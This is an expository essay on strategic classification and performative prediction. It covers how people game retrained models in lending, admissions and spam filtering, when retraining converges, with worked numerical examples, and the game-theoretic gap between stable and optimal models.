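# Arms races between strategic users and retrained models

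## How users and a retrained model come to shape each other

Banks, employers, search engines and email providers use statistical models to score, rank or filter people and the things people send. Anyone who would gain from a better score has a reason to change the data the model uses. The institution periodically fits a new model to recent data, which include those changes. The *retraining loop* is the repeated sequence in which an institution deploys a model, people respond to it, and the institution records their behaviour and fits a new model to the record.

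People disagree about whether the sequence ends anywhere. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write that people often regard retraining as a "cat and mouse game of chasing a moving target". They instead propose seeing it as a process that can bring a model to an equilibrium. Both views may be right, about different loops or different parts of the same loop, and telling which view applies where requires some vocabulary.

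### One turn of the loop

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), uses the running example of a bank that wants to automate its lending. The bank has a file on each past borrower, which holds *features*, the facts the model takes as input (income, balances, payment dates), and a *label*, the fact the bank wants to predict, here whether the borrower defaulted. *Training* searches for the model parameters, such as the weight on each feature, that minimize the *loss*, a number that grows as the predicted risks depart from the recorded labels. The trained model turns an applicant's features into a predicted risk of default between 0 and 1, and the bank lends if the risk is below a threshold.

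The bank deploys the model. Applicants learn something about it, perhaps from a broker or from their own rejections, and some respond, for instance by changing their payment patterns. The bank records the new features at once. Labels come later, because a default takes months or years to show, and they come only for applicants who got a loan. Once it has enough labels, the bank retrains the model, and the next turn starts with a model that reflects how people behaved under the previous one.

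Suppose that past borrowers with at least $1,000 in their accounts rarely defaulted, so a lender's model favors applicants with that balance. Applicants learn this, and those with weak finances borrow money for a week to reach it. Many of them later default, so the retrained model gives the balance less weight. Padding an account now helps little and fewer people do it, so after another round or two the balance may predict default nearly as well as it first did. The weight on the balance could then rise again and restart the cycle, or it could settle at an intermediate value where a few people pad their accounts and the balance still carries some information. Applicants could also switch to manipulating another feature.

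The bank can also change the outcome without anyone acting strategically. In Perdomo and colleagues' version, the bank charges a high interest rate when it predicts a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues think the bank might solve this by letting the prediction depend on the interest rate. They consider strategic changes by customers a harder problem, because those changes break the correlations the model learned from the old files.

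### What a response costs, and whether it changes anything real

Most of the theory assumes that people weigh the benefit of changing their features against the cost. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), a person with features *x* picks the change *a* that maximizes *f(x + a) − c(a; x)*, where *f* is the model's verdict and *c* is the cost of the change. That choice is the person's *best response*. The cost includes money, time and anything else the person gives up by changing. For example, a spammer who gets a message past a filter by deleting its malware link gives up what the message was meant to achieve.

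A user's response to a model is *gaming* if it changes the features the model sees but not the quality the model tries to predict, and *improvement* if it changes the quality itself. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company whose hiring model counts contributions to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, but gaming if skill leads people to contribute and contributing teaches them nothing. The feature rises by the same amount either way, so telling the two apart requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a model to reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering that causal structure.

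A model that relies only on a symptom of quality can still encourage improvement, if people find it easier to change the cause and the symptom together than to fake the symptom alone. Knowing which features a model uses is therefore not enough to tell whether it encourages improvement.

Retraining has little to correct when applicants become safer borrowers, because their labels improve along with their features. When applicants instead game the model, their features change without any change in their labels, so the next model will give those features less weight.

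### Strategic classification

*Strategic classification* is the problem of classifying people who can change their features, at a cost, after learning something about the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury studies labelled examples and publishes a classifier that answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, who knows the classifier, can then change the features at a cost. Jury classifies the altered features, but its payoff is the share of people for whom the answer matches the true class of their *original* features, so the model treats every change as gaming. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to Contestant, who therefore changes the features only if the lowest-cost change that gains acceptance costs less than 2.

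"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might like to use it, but parents who find out can buy books just to get their child in. We can use invented figures to illustrate how the school, which plays the role of Jury, can respond. Suppose a place is worth $200 to every family and a book costs $5. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get in, since a fortieth would bring the bill to the full value of the place. If the school wants to admit the families who originally owned more than 100 books, it should publish a cut-off of 140. A family that starts with 101 books will buy 39 and get in, while a family that starts with 100 would need 40 and so won't buy any.

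Every decision is correct, but deserving families with 101 to 139 books have to buy books they will never read to get a place they would have got without buying any if nobody had manipulated the test. Miller and colleagues point to several later papers on this kind of social cost, which arises when a classifier guards against gaming by becoming stricter with everyone.

The school can do all this because it knows the price of a book and the value of a place. The original game likewise assumes that both players know the cost function and that Jury moves once. A bank that retrains every year usually knows neither its applicants' cost function nor how much they value a loan, and must infer both from the applications its last model attracted.

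Institutions often cite gaming as their reason for keeping a model private. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a reliable defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions.

### What it would mean for the loop to settle

Three things can happen to a quantity in the long run. It can come to *rest*, staying at one value apart from random noise. It can *cycle*, returning repeatedly to earlier values. Or it can *escalate*, moving in one direction with no sign of stopping.

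At least four features of a retraining loop can each rest, cycle or escalate. The first is the model's parameters; a model is called performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. The second is the error rate, the share of decisions the institution gets wrong. The third is the tactics people use, which rest when people stick to the same tricks, cycle when old tricks come back into use, and escalate when new kinds keep appearing. The fourth is the money and effort that both sides spend.

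These do not always go together. In a version of the school example, books get cheaper each year, and the school learns the new price in time to adjust its cut-off. For each number from 0 to 300, one family has that many books.

| Year | Price of a book | Published cut-off | Wrong decisions | Families buying books | Total spent on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 140 | 0 | 39 | $3,900 |
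| 2 | $2.50 | 180 | 0 | 79 | $7,900 |
| 3 | $1.25 | 260 | 0 | 159 | $15,900 |

The error rate stays at zero, and the tactics don't change, since buying books is the only one anyone uses. But the cut-off, the model's only parameter, rises every year, and the families' spending roughly doubles. An inspector who looked only at accuracy would conclude that this loop had settled in its first year. Parameters can also stay fixed while results get worse, as when a bank never updates its model and its losses climb.

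### Older accounts of predictions that change their object

The worry that a prediction may change what it predicts is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome.

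Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described a forecast that makes itself true. Merton (1948), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, opens with a parable in which a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The prophet can then cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. A lender's records can mislead in the same way if it charges risky-looking customers more and they default, because the higher charges may have contributed to the defaults. Retraining on those records will confirm the first model. Merton also mentions a literal arms race, in which two nations, each convinced that war is inevitable, keep enlarging their stockpiles in response to each other and so help to bring the war about. A footnote names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the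 prophecy from coming true.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts, published the same year, answered Morgenstern's pessimism mathematically. Let *R(p)* be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces *p*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If *R* is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal *R(p) = p* at some point. The forecast at that point comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

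A forecaster may never find a correct forecast even when one exists. If drivers avoid crowds so strongly that the share who take a bridge is exactly one minus the share a traffic service announces, an announcement of 50 per cent will come true. But a service that starts at 90 per cent and then always announces the previous day's actual share will alternate between 90 and 10 per cent for ever. If the drivers react half as strongly, with *R(p) = 0.75 − 0.5p*, the same method produces announcements of 90, 30, 60, 45 and 52.5 per cent, which converge on 50.

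Economists found similar problems with the original result. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of the result to farm prices. Under a perfect public forecast, prices swing less and less until they reach equilibrium (given certain stability conditions), but under an imperfect one they never reach it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

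In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. In one of his examples, police forces were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, and burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed.

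The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar idea through monetary policy, as he recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the chosen targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked offhand that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. Goodhart adds that authorities also like to show that they have met their targets, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. For that reason, an institution's own figures for its error rate deserve some suspicion.

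Robert Lucas supplied the economic theory behind such breakdowns. An equation estimated from past data reflects the decisions people made under past policy. When the policy changes, people decide differently, so the equation changes too.

Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas explain why the first model fails. They say less about later models, after the institution has repeatedly re-estimated the relationship and people have responded each time. Kehrenberg and colleagues caution against treating the whole subject as a restatement of Goodhart's law, because drivers who follow a route forecast can make it wrong without trying to manipulate anything.

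### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can prove that the loop of user response and retraining must settle, or that it need not, given a rule for how people respond. The result depends heavily on that rule. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, which rules out a population that has learned a new trick between deployments. We can learn about the model's parameters from such theorems, and often about its error, but little about how people invent new tactics.

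Simulations can run through hundreds of turns and track all four measures at once, but their weakness is that researchers have to assume how the simulated people behave. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, but had to guess how hard it would be for a spammer to change each attribute. They then checked whether the method still worked when those guesses were wrong, which helps, but the guesses still weren't based on observing spammers.

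In experiments, real people respond to a model, and they try strategies that no programmer anticipated. But experiments are typically short, the stakes are small, and the experimenter decides which features participants can change. A few rounds are rarely enough to distinguish escalation from the early stages of slow convergence.

Records of payment fraud cover decades and involve real money, but they also reflect other changes over that time, such as new kinds of card, new laws and the growth of online shopping. To isolate the effect of retraining, someone would have to rerun the period without it, which is impossible. The loss rate can also stay flat even if both sides are spending more.

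Case histories are the best source on tactics because they describe how users gamed a model and how the institution responded. They are a poor guide to how common each outcome is, because institutions keep many of their models secret and writers choose cases where something visibly went wrong. Cases where users and the model settled into a stable pattern without obvious trouble are therefore likely to be missing.

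## Theory: when repeated retraining comes to rest

Most of the mathematics on retraining concerns a simplified loop in which people always respond to a given model in the same way and the institution fits its next model to the resulting data. Whether the model's parameters eventually stop changing depends mainly on how strongly people respond. Retraining can settle on a model that predicts badly.

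### Stable models and optimal models

The *distribution map* is a rule that assigns to a model's parameters, *θ*, the data that appear when an institution deploys that model, written *D(θ)*. For a lender, *D(θ)* describes the balances that applicants show after padding their accounts, together with whether they later repay. *Performative prediction* is prediction in which deploying the model changes the data it is later applied to. Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case, in which everyone in the original population makes their best response to *θ*, and *D(θ)* combines their altered features with their original labels.

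A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on *D(θ)*, the data it brings about. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to *D(θ)*, so that retraining on that data returns the same model.

An institution can test for stability by refitting a model to its own records and checking whether the parameters change. Testing for optimality is much harder because it requires knowing how people would have responded to models the institution never deployed.

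The school published a cut-off of 140 books to admit the families who originally owned more than 100. That cut-off is performatively optimal because it makes no mistakes once families have responded. But in the resulting records no family owns between 101 and 139 books, so every cut-off from 101 to 140 fits equally well. The cut-off of 140 is stable under the definition because no other cut-off fits these records better. A training program that put the cut-off in the middle of the gap would still move it to 120, and the 20 families with 81 to 100 books could then buy enough books to be admitted.

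### The contraction theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rules out ties like this one and then limits how strongly people may respond. It has three assumptions:

- **Sensitivity.** If two models are a distance *r* apart, the data they produce are at most *εr* apart, where *ε* is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that someone would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other. If every applicant's balance rises by $50, the distance is 50.
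- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change, varies by at most *β* for each unit of change in the model or in a data point. This rules out kinks.
- **Strong convexity.** Plotted against the parameters, the loss is a bowl whose slope grows by at least *γ* for each unit of distance from the bottom. Every set of data then has exactly one best model.

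The *contraction factor* is *ρ = εβ/γ* (rho). By the theorem, if *ρ* is below 1, retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting point. The proof can be illustrated with two hypothetical banks in identical towns, whose models are a distance *r* apart.

1. Applicants respond to each bank's model. By sensitivity, the two banks collect data that are at most *εr* apart.
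2. Both banks retrain. Bank B's new model lies at the bottom of B's bowl, where the slope is zero. Bank A's data differ from B's by at most *εr*, so by smoothness the slope of A's bowl at that same model is at most *βεr*.
3. The slope of A's bowl grows by at least *γ* for each unit of distance from the bottom. B's new model is therefore at most *βεr/γ*, or *ρr*, from A's new model.
4. Each retraining thus multiplies the gap between the banks by *ρ* or less. Suppose B already uses a stable model, which retraining leaves alone. After *t* retrainings, A's distance from that model is at most *ρ* to the power *t* times what it was at the start.

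The same argument shows that a stable model exists. Each time a bank retrains, its model moves at most *ρ* times as far as it did the time before, so the total distance is finite and the models converge to a stable one. There cannot be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also shrink the gap between them.

Convergence can still be slow. Cutting the distance to a hundredth of its starting value takes 7 retrainings at *ρ* = 0.5, but 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. A bank that retrains once a year could see little sign of convergence for decades, even in a loop that provably settles.

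The theorem also assumes that the bank sees the whole population. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues show only that the model ends up close to the stable one, and their proof requires *ρ* to be below one half. The people in the sample may also react to the model. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation company that tests new route predictions on users in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the trial users react in ways that make the predictions accurate, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them wrong. The more people change their behaviour in response to the model, the less the company can conclude from its trial.

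### A loop with one number

In the simplest example, which Perdomo and colleagues use in one of their proofs, the model is a single number, *θ*, that predicts an average. When the institution predicts *θ*, the outcome is *1 + sθ*. The loss is the squared error, so the best fit is the outcome just observed, and retraining replaces *θ* with *1 + sθ*. Here *β* equals *γ*, and *ρ* is the absolute value of *s*.

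| *s* | Successive models, starting from 0 | What happens | Stable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Rests at 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Rests at 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates for ever | 1/2 |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Runs away | −5 |

A positive *s* makes predictions partly self-fulfilling, as when a site promotes the videos it expects people to watch. A negative *s* makes them partly self-defeating, as when drivers avoid a bridge that is predicted to be crowded.

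All four loops have a stable model, but retraining reaches it only in the first two. (At *s* = 1 there is no stable model, since no number equals itself plus one.) The squared error follows the same pattern as the parameters, falling to zero when *s* is 0.5 or −0.5, staying at 1 in every round when *s* is −1, and growing from 1 to 1.44 to 2.07 when *s* is 1.2.

Slower updating can prevent the alternation that comes from overcorrecting. With *s* = −1, if the institution moves its model only halfway towards the new best fit, the model goes from 0 to 1/2 and stays there. With *s* = 1.2, half-steps only delay the runaway, because each new outcome is still further out than the last prediction.

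### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption. When people respond too strongly, the result can be a runaway loop like the one with *s* = 1.2.

To show why the loss must be strongly convex, they use a linear loss, *yθ* times a positive constant, where *y* is the outcome and the model *θ* is a number between −1 and 1. People respond so that *y* = *εθ*. Because the loss is a straight line in *θ*, any slope, however slight, puts its minimum at one end of the range. If *θ* is even slightly positive, *y* is positive too, and the best model is −1. That model makes *y* negative, so the best model becomes 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small *ε* is.

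The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a kink. Retraining alternates between 2 and *−1/(2ε)*, where *ε* is how strongly people respond to the model, so the swings get wider as people respond less. At *ε* = 0.01, the model alternates between 2 and −50.

These counterexamples show that dropping any one assumption means the guarantee no longer covers every loop. A loop with *ρ* above 1 may still settle if people respond mildly to the models the institution actually deploys, because sensitivity measures the largest response to any change of model.

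In strategic classification, sensitivity reflects how easily people can game the model. Perdomo and colleagues analyze a lender whose applicants must put in effort that rises with the square of the change they make. Each applicant then shifts each feature they can manipulate by *ε* times the weight the model gives it, and halving the effort needed for a given change doubles *ε*. If gaming gets easier over the years, a retraining loop that used to settle can therefore move outside the range where the theorem guarantees that it will.

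### Settling on a worse model

In the one-number loop the stable model makes no errors, so it is also optimal. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. Half the population has a feature *X* equal to +1 and half has −1. The model predicts that the outcome will occur with probability *1/2 + θX*. The true probability is *1/2 + μX + εθX*, where *μ* is the real difference between the groups and *ε* is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome.

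Let *μ* be 0.2 and *ε* be 0.3. Each round of retraining replaces *θ* with *0.2 + 0.3θ*, so *θ* converges to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. This stable model predicts a probability of about 79 per cent for the +1 group and 21 per cent for the other, and both figures are correct. Its average squared error is 0.168, all of it due to chance.

The optimal model has *θ* = 0.5. It predicts 100 per cent and 0 per cent, when the true figures are 85 and 15, yet its average squared error is only 0.15. Its exaggerated predictions push outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. If an institution started with this model and retrained, *θ* would go from 0.5 to 0.35 to 0.305 and on towards 0.286. Each new model would be the best fit to the latest data but, once deployed, would have a higher error than the one it replaced.

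Perdomo and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to the sensitivity, so the difference hardly matters when people barely respond. When they respond more, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, according to earlier proofs cited by Farina and Perdomo (2026) in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. The coin example shows this if *μ* is changed to 0 and *ε* to 0.6, with *θ* kept between −0.5 and 0.5. Retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.6 each time, so it always converges to 0, a model that predicts 50 per cent for everyone and has an error of 0.25. Every other model has a lower error, down to 0.20 for the two extreme ones.

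A model that no longer changes when retrained may still have a much higher error than necessary. In strategic classification, the optimal model is the one an institution would choose if it moved first and foresaw everyone's response, but ordinary retraining does not anticipate those responses.

### When people respond strongly

The obvious remedies for a loop with *ρ* above 1 are to change the training objective or to look for the stable model with a more sophisticated method than repeated retraining.

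*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines the first remedy by extending the one-number loop to a whole catalogue of items. A video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The true watch time is the sum of the video's quality, which the model cannot affect, and a multiple of the prediction, because the site promotes videos with high predictions. Hardt adds a penalty of *δ* times the square of the prediction to the loss. Retraining then divides each new prediction by *1 + δ*, so a large enough penalty makes the loop converge however strong the feedback is.

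With a penalty of *δ* = 1, the runaway loop with *s* = 1.2 produces the models 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and so on, which come to rest at 1.25. The actual outcome there is 2.5, so the institution has settled on a model that predicts half of what happens. This may not matter to a video site if the feedback is equally strong for every video, because the predictions are then proportional to quality and the ranking is right even though the levels are wrong. If the feedback varies, the ranking can be wrong too. With the same penalty, a video of quality 1 with feedback of 1.2 ends up with a prediction of 1.25, while a better video of quality 1.1 with feedback of 0.5 gets only 0.73.

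Hardt also shows that an institution can compute the stable model from two retrainings. In the runaway loop, the first three models are 0, 1 and 2.2. The second step is 1.2 times as long as the first, and from this ratio the institution can work out the strength of the feedback and then the stable model, −5. The calculation works only if the response is exactly linear. A watch time of −5 minutes is impossible, so real responses can be linear only over some range.

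Computational hardness limits the second remedy. In January 2026, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model becomes *PPAD-complete* once *ρ* is slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though the solution may be very hard to find. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines it through a puzzle called End-of-Line. The puzzle is like walking through a building with one-way corridors, where each room has at most one entrance and one exit. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. If you keep walking, you must eventually reach a room with no exit, because the building is finite and you can never re-enter a room you have left. But the number of rooms grows exponentially with the length of the building's description,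 so the walk may take too long to finish.

A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class PPAD, which also includes finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack a fast general method, but there is evidence from cryptography that they do. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 result that derives the hardness of PPAD from two assumptions about problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

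The problem is hard even with a squared loss and a linear response, although the one-number loop takes only a line of algebra to solve. The difficulty comes from having many parameters with limits on each. Solving the loop requires finding which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The threshold is also sharp. For a tolerance of 0.001, the problem is already hard for some loops with *ρ* no higher than about 1.07, while Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast method for loops with *ρ* much closer to 1.

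Retraining is one way to compute a stable model. If it always reached one quickly, it would be a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on any unproven assumption, that when a method learns only by deploying models and retraining on the results, the number of deployments it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

These worst-case results may not apply to gaming. The proof uses loops with responses chosen to make the problem hard, whereas people in strategic classification respond by weighing costs and benefits. Anagnostides and colleagues proved the same hardness for strategic classification only when the institution also sets the costs, such as through audits and penalties. They leave the ordinary version open and suspect it may be easier.

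### Choosing among several models at random

A stable model can be hard to find and may not exist. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models. This is a *stable mixture* if no single fixed model would do better on the data the mixture produces.

Their method for finding one comes from online learning, the study of learners that must keep predicting while the data change. A learner's *regret* is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever data arrive, even if an opponent picks them after seeing the current model. Retraining on all the data collected so far is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded.

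Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret learner produces a stable mixture of models, whatever the size or shape of people's responses. Suppose a bank has deployed 100 models, one a month, and each month's applicants responded to that month's model. No regret means that the bank's average loss is hardly higher than that of the best single model for all 100 months of data. Picking one of the 100 months at random gives a model together with data from people who were responding to it, just as deploying a random choice among the 100 models would. The mixture's average loss is therefore also hardly higher than that of the best single model on the data the mixture produces, apart from sampling noise that averages out.

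This matters because responses often jump, and no finite sensitivity can describe a jump. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted risk that triggers extra help. In an earlier, simple example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a number between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the data are 1 if the model is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No single model is stable, because retraining moves any model up to 1/2 to 1 and any model above 1/2 to 0.

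| Round | Retrained on latest data | Loss | Retrained on all data so far | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.33 |

If an institution retrains only on the latest data, its model alternates forever and is as wrong as it can be in every round. If it keeps all its data, its model stays at or just above 1/2, and its loss approaches 1/4, the lowest any model can achieve here. The two cases differ only in how much past data the institution uses, so discarding old data causes the cycle in this loop, even though a common reason for discarding them is that they go stale.

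Keeping old data can slow the runaway loop without stopping it. With *s* = 1.2, the model reaches about 187 after 20 retrainings if the institution uses only the latest data and about 5 if it uses all the data, and it is still growing in both cases. Farina and Perdomo's theorem does not apply because it requires a bounded loss, and the loss in this loop can grow without limit.

In practice, the loss must also be convex. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) construct a non-convex loss for which no mixture comes close to being stable. Training a neural network generally involves a non-convex loss, so the guarantee does not cover many of the models institutions now use.

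Even where the guarantee holds, it is weaker than the word "stable" suggests. It compares the mixture with how a fixed model would have done on the mixture's data, but a different model would have produced different data. The error can therefore stay high. In the altered coin example, the model that predicts 50 per cent for everyone is stable and has the highest error of any available model. The institution may also have to keep switching between models, so the parameters need not settle. People who game the model may then have to adapt to each new draw, and the theorem does not limit what they spend on this because the loss counts only the institution's prediction errors.

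### How many models an institution must deploy

The method in Farina and Perdomo's first paper can require very many deployments. With a convex loss, the shortfall from exact stability shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models deployed, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes on the order of a million deployments. In their second paper, from September 2026, they note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

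The method in that paper needs only about *d log(1/error)* deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters. For 10 parameters and an allowed error of 0.001, this is about 70 deployments, leaving constants aside, which would take such a platform two to three years. The institution deploys a model from the middle of the range of possible models and measures which way the loss slopes on the resulting data. It uses that slope to discard a large part of the range, then repeats with what remains. At the end it calculates how often to use each model it has tried. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when the allowed error is small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

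About 70 deployments is feasible, but the number rises in proportion to *d*, and a model with a million parameters would need millions. The method is also a deliberate search, in which the institution deploys models to learn how people respond to them. A bank that just refits its model every year is not doing this search, so the new bound does not apply to how soon that bank will settle.

The same paper shows that if *ρ* is at most 1, an institution can average the parameters of the models in the kind of mixture the search produces and obtain a single stable model. This works even at *ρ* = 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate for ever.

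### Populations with a memory and a world that moves

So far the data have depended only on the current model, but real applicants may still be acting on what they learned about last year's model. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let each round's data depend on both the current model and the previous round's data. At equilibrium, the population no longer changes under the model, and the model is the best fit to that population.

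Memory makes convergence harder to guarantee. In one of their examples, the new outcome is 1 + *ε* × (old outcome) + *ε* × (prediction). After retraining, the prediction equals the old outcome, so the two effects add up and the loop behaves like the one-number loop with *s* = 2*ε*. At *ε* = 0.6, a population without memory would settle, but this one follows the same runaway path as *s* = 1.2 in the table.

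Brown and colleagues also consider groups that learn about the model at different speeds, so that some people respond to the current model and others to older ones. Retraining still converges if *ρ* is below 1. An institution can instead wait for every group to catch up before it retrains. This can reduce the amount of retraining but tends to take longer overall. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that people respond by a fixed rule, let alone measure the rule's sensitivity. In their September paper, Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak, smooth responses "patently false in practice".

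Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as recessions and holidays. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) assumes that a share *α* of each round's data comes from an outside source that the model cannot influence, and that the rest responds to the model as before. The outside share weakens the feedback, multiplying the contraction factor by *1 − α*. If a quarter of the data came from outside, a loop with *ρ* = 1.2 would have a factor of 0.9, and retraining would again move the model towards the stable point.

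The stable point now moves whenever the outside data change, and the retrained model lags behind it. If the factor is 0.5 and the stable point moves by one unit each round, the lag eventually settles to at most two units. The model's error can then stay modest while its parameters drift for as long as the outside data keep changing. Hardt shows that if outside conditions repeat, say with the seasons, and the feedback is weak enough, the model also settles into a cycle. An observer could easily mistake this cycle for a contest between the institution and its users.

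None of this covers people who invent a new trick because the institution has blocked the old one, since their behaviour neither follows a fixed rule nor is independent of the model. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to such cases by letting the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. A no-regret learner still does about as well, on average, as the best single model chosen with hindsight for the same data. Farina and Perdomo call a run of models that meets this standard a performatively stable sequence. The school that kept raising its cut-off as books got cheaper easily meets the standard because it made no wrong decisions, even though the cut-off and the families' spending rose every year.

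## Theory: who moves first and how fast each side learns

Game theorists explain the difference between stable and optimal models by the order of moves. In a *Stackelberg* game, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding, so the leader picks the move that gives the best result after the follower responds. At a *Nash* equilibrium, neither player leads, and each strategy is a best reply to the other.

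An institution that anticipates how users will respond aims for the Stackelberg outcome, which is the performatively optimal model. Naive retraining treats the latest behaviour as fixed, so it can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, where the model is performatively stable.

### A pass mark that people can fake

Suppose a licensing body tests applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Anyone can use tricks to add up to 0.2 to their score without learning anything, and a pass is worth that much effort to them but no more. Applicants know the pass mark and fake only as much as they need.

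The body starts with a pass mark of 0.5, which classified every applicant correctly before anyone faked. Applicants with true scores from 0.3 up to 0.5 now fake a score of 0.5, so 20 per cent of the population pass without being qualified. The body later finds that nearly everyone who scored exactly 0.5 was unqualified, and it raises the mark to 0.51 to exclude them. Applicants respond by faking a score of 0.51, and the body raises the mark again.

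With each step, more of the people at the mark are qualified. At 0.6, they have true scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and about half are qualified. Raising the mark further would exclude at least as many qualified people as unqualified ones, so retraining stops. The 10 per cent of the population with true scores between 0.4 and 0.5 still pass.

A body that anticipated the faking would set the mark at 0.7 from the start. Someone with a true score of 0.5 can barely reach it by faking, and nobody below 0.5 can, so the body makes no errors. But the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7, who are 20 per cent of the population, must fake to pass.

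| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who must fake | Average faking by the unqualified | Average faking by the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0.020 |

The last two columns give the points of score faked, averaged over the whole population. They add up to 0.02 at every mark, because the people who fake are always those within 0.2 below it. A stricter mark shifts faking from unqualified people to qualified ones without reducing the total.

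Here, any mark from 0.6 to 0.7 is a Nash equilibrium. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that in models of this kind the Nash equilibria form an interval with the Stackelberg mark at the top. Naive retraining stops at 0.6 because it starts below the interval and 0.6 is the first equilibrium it reaches.

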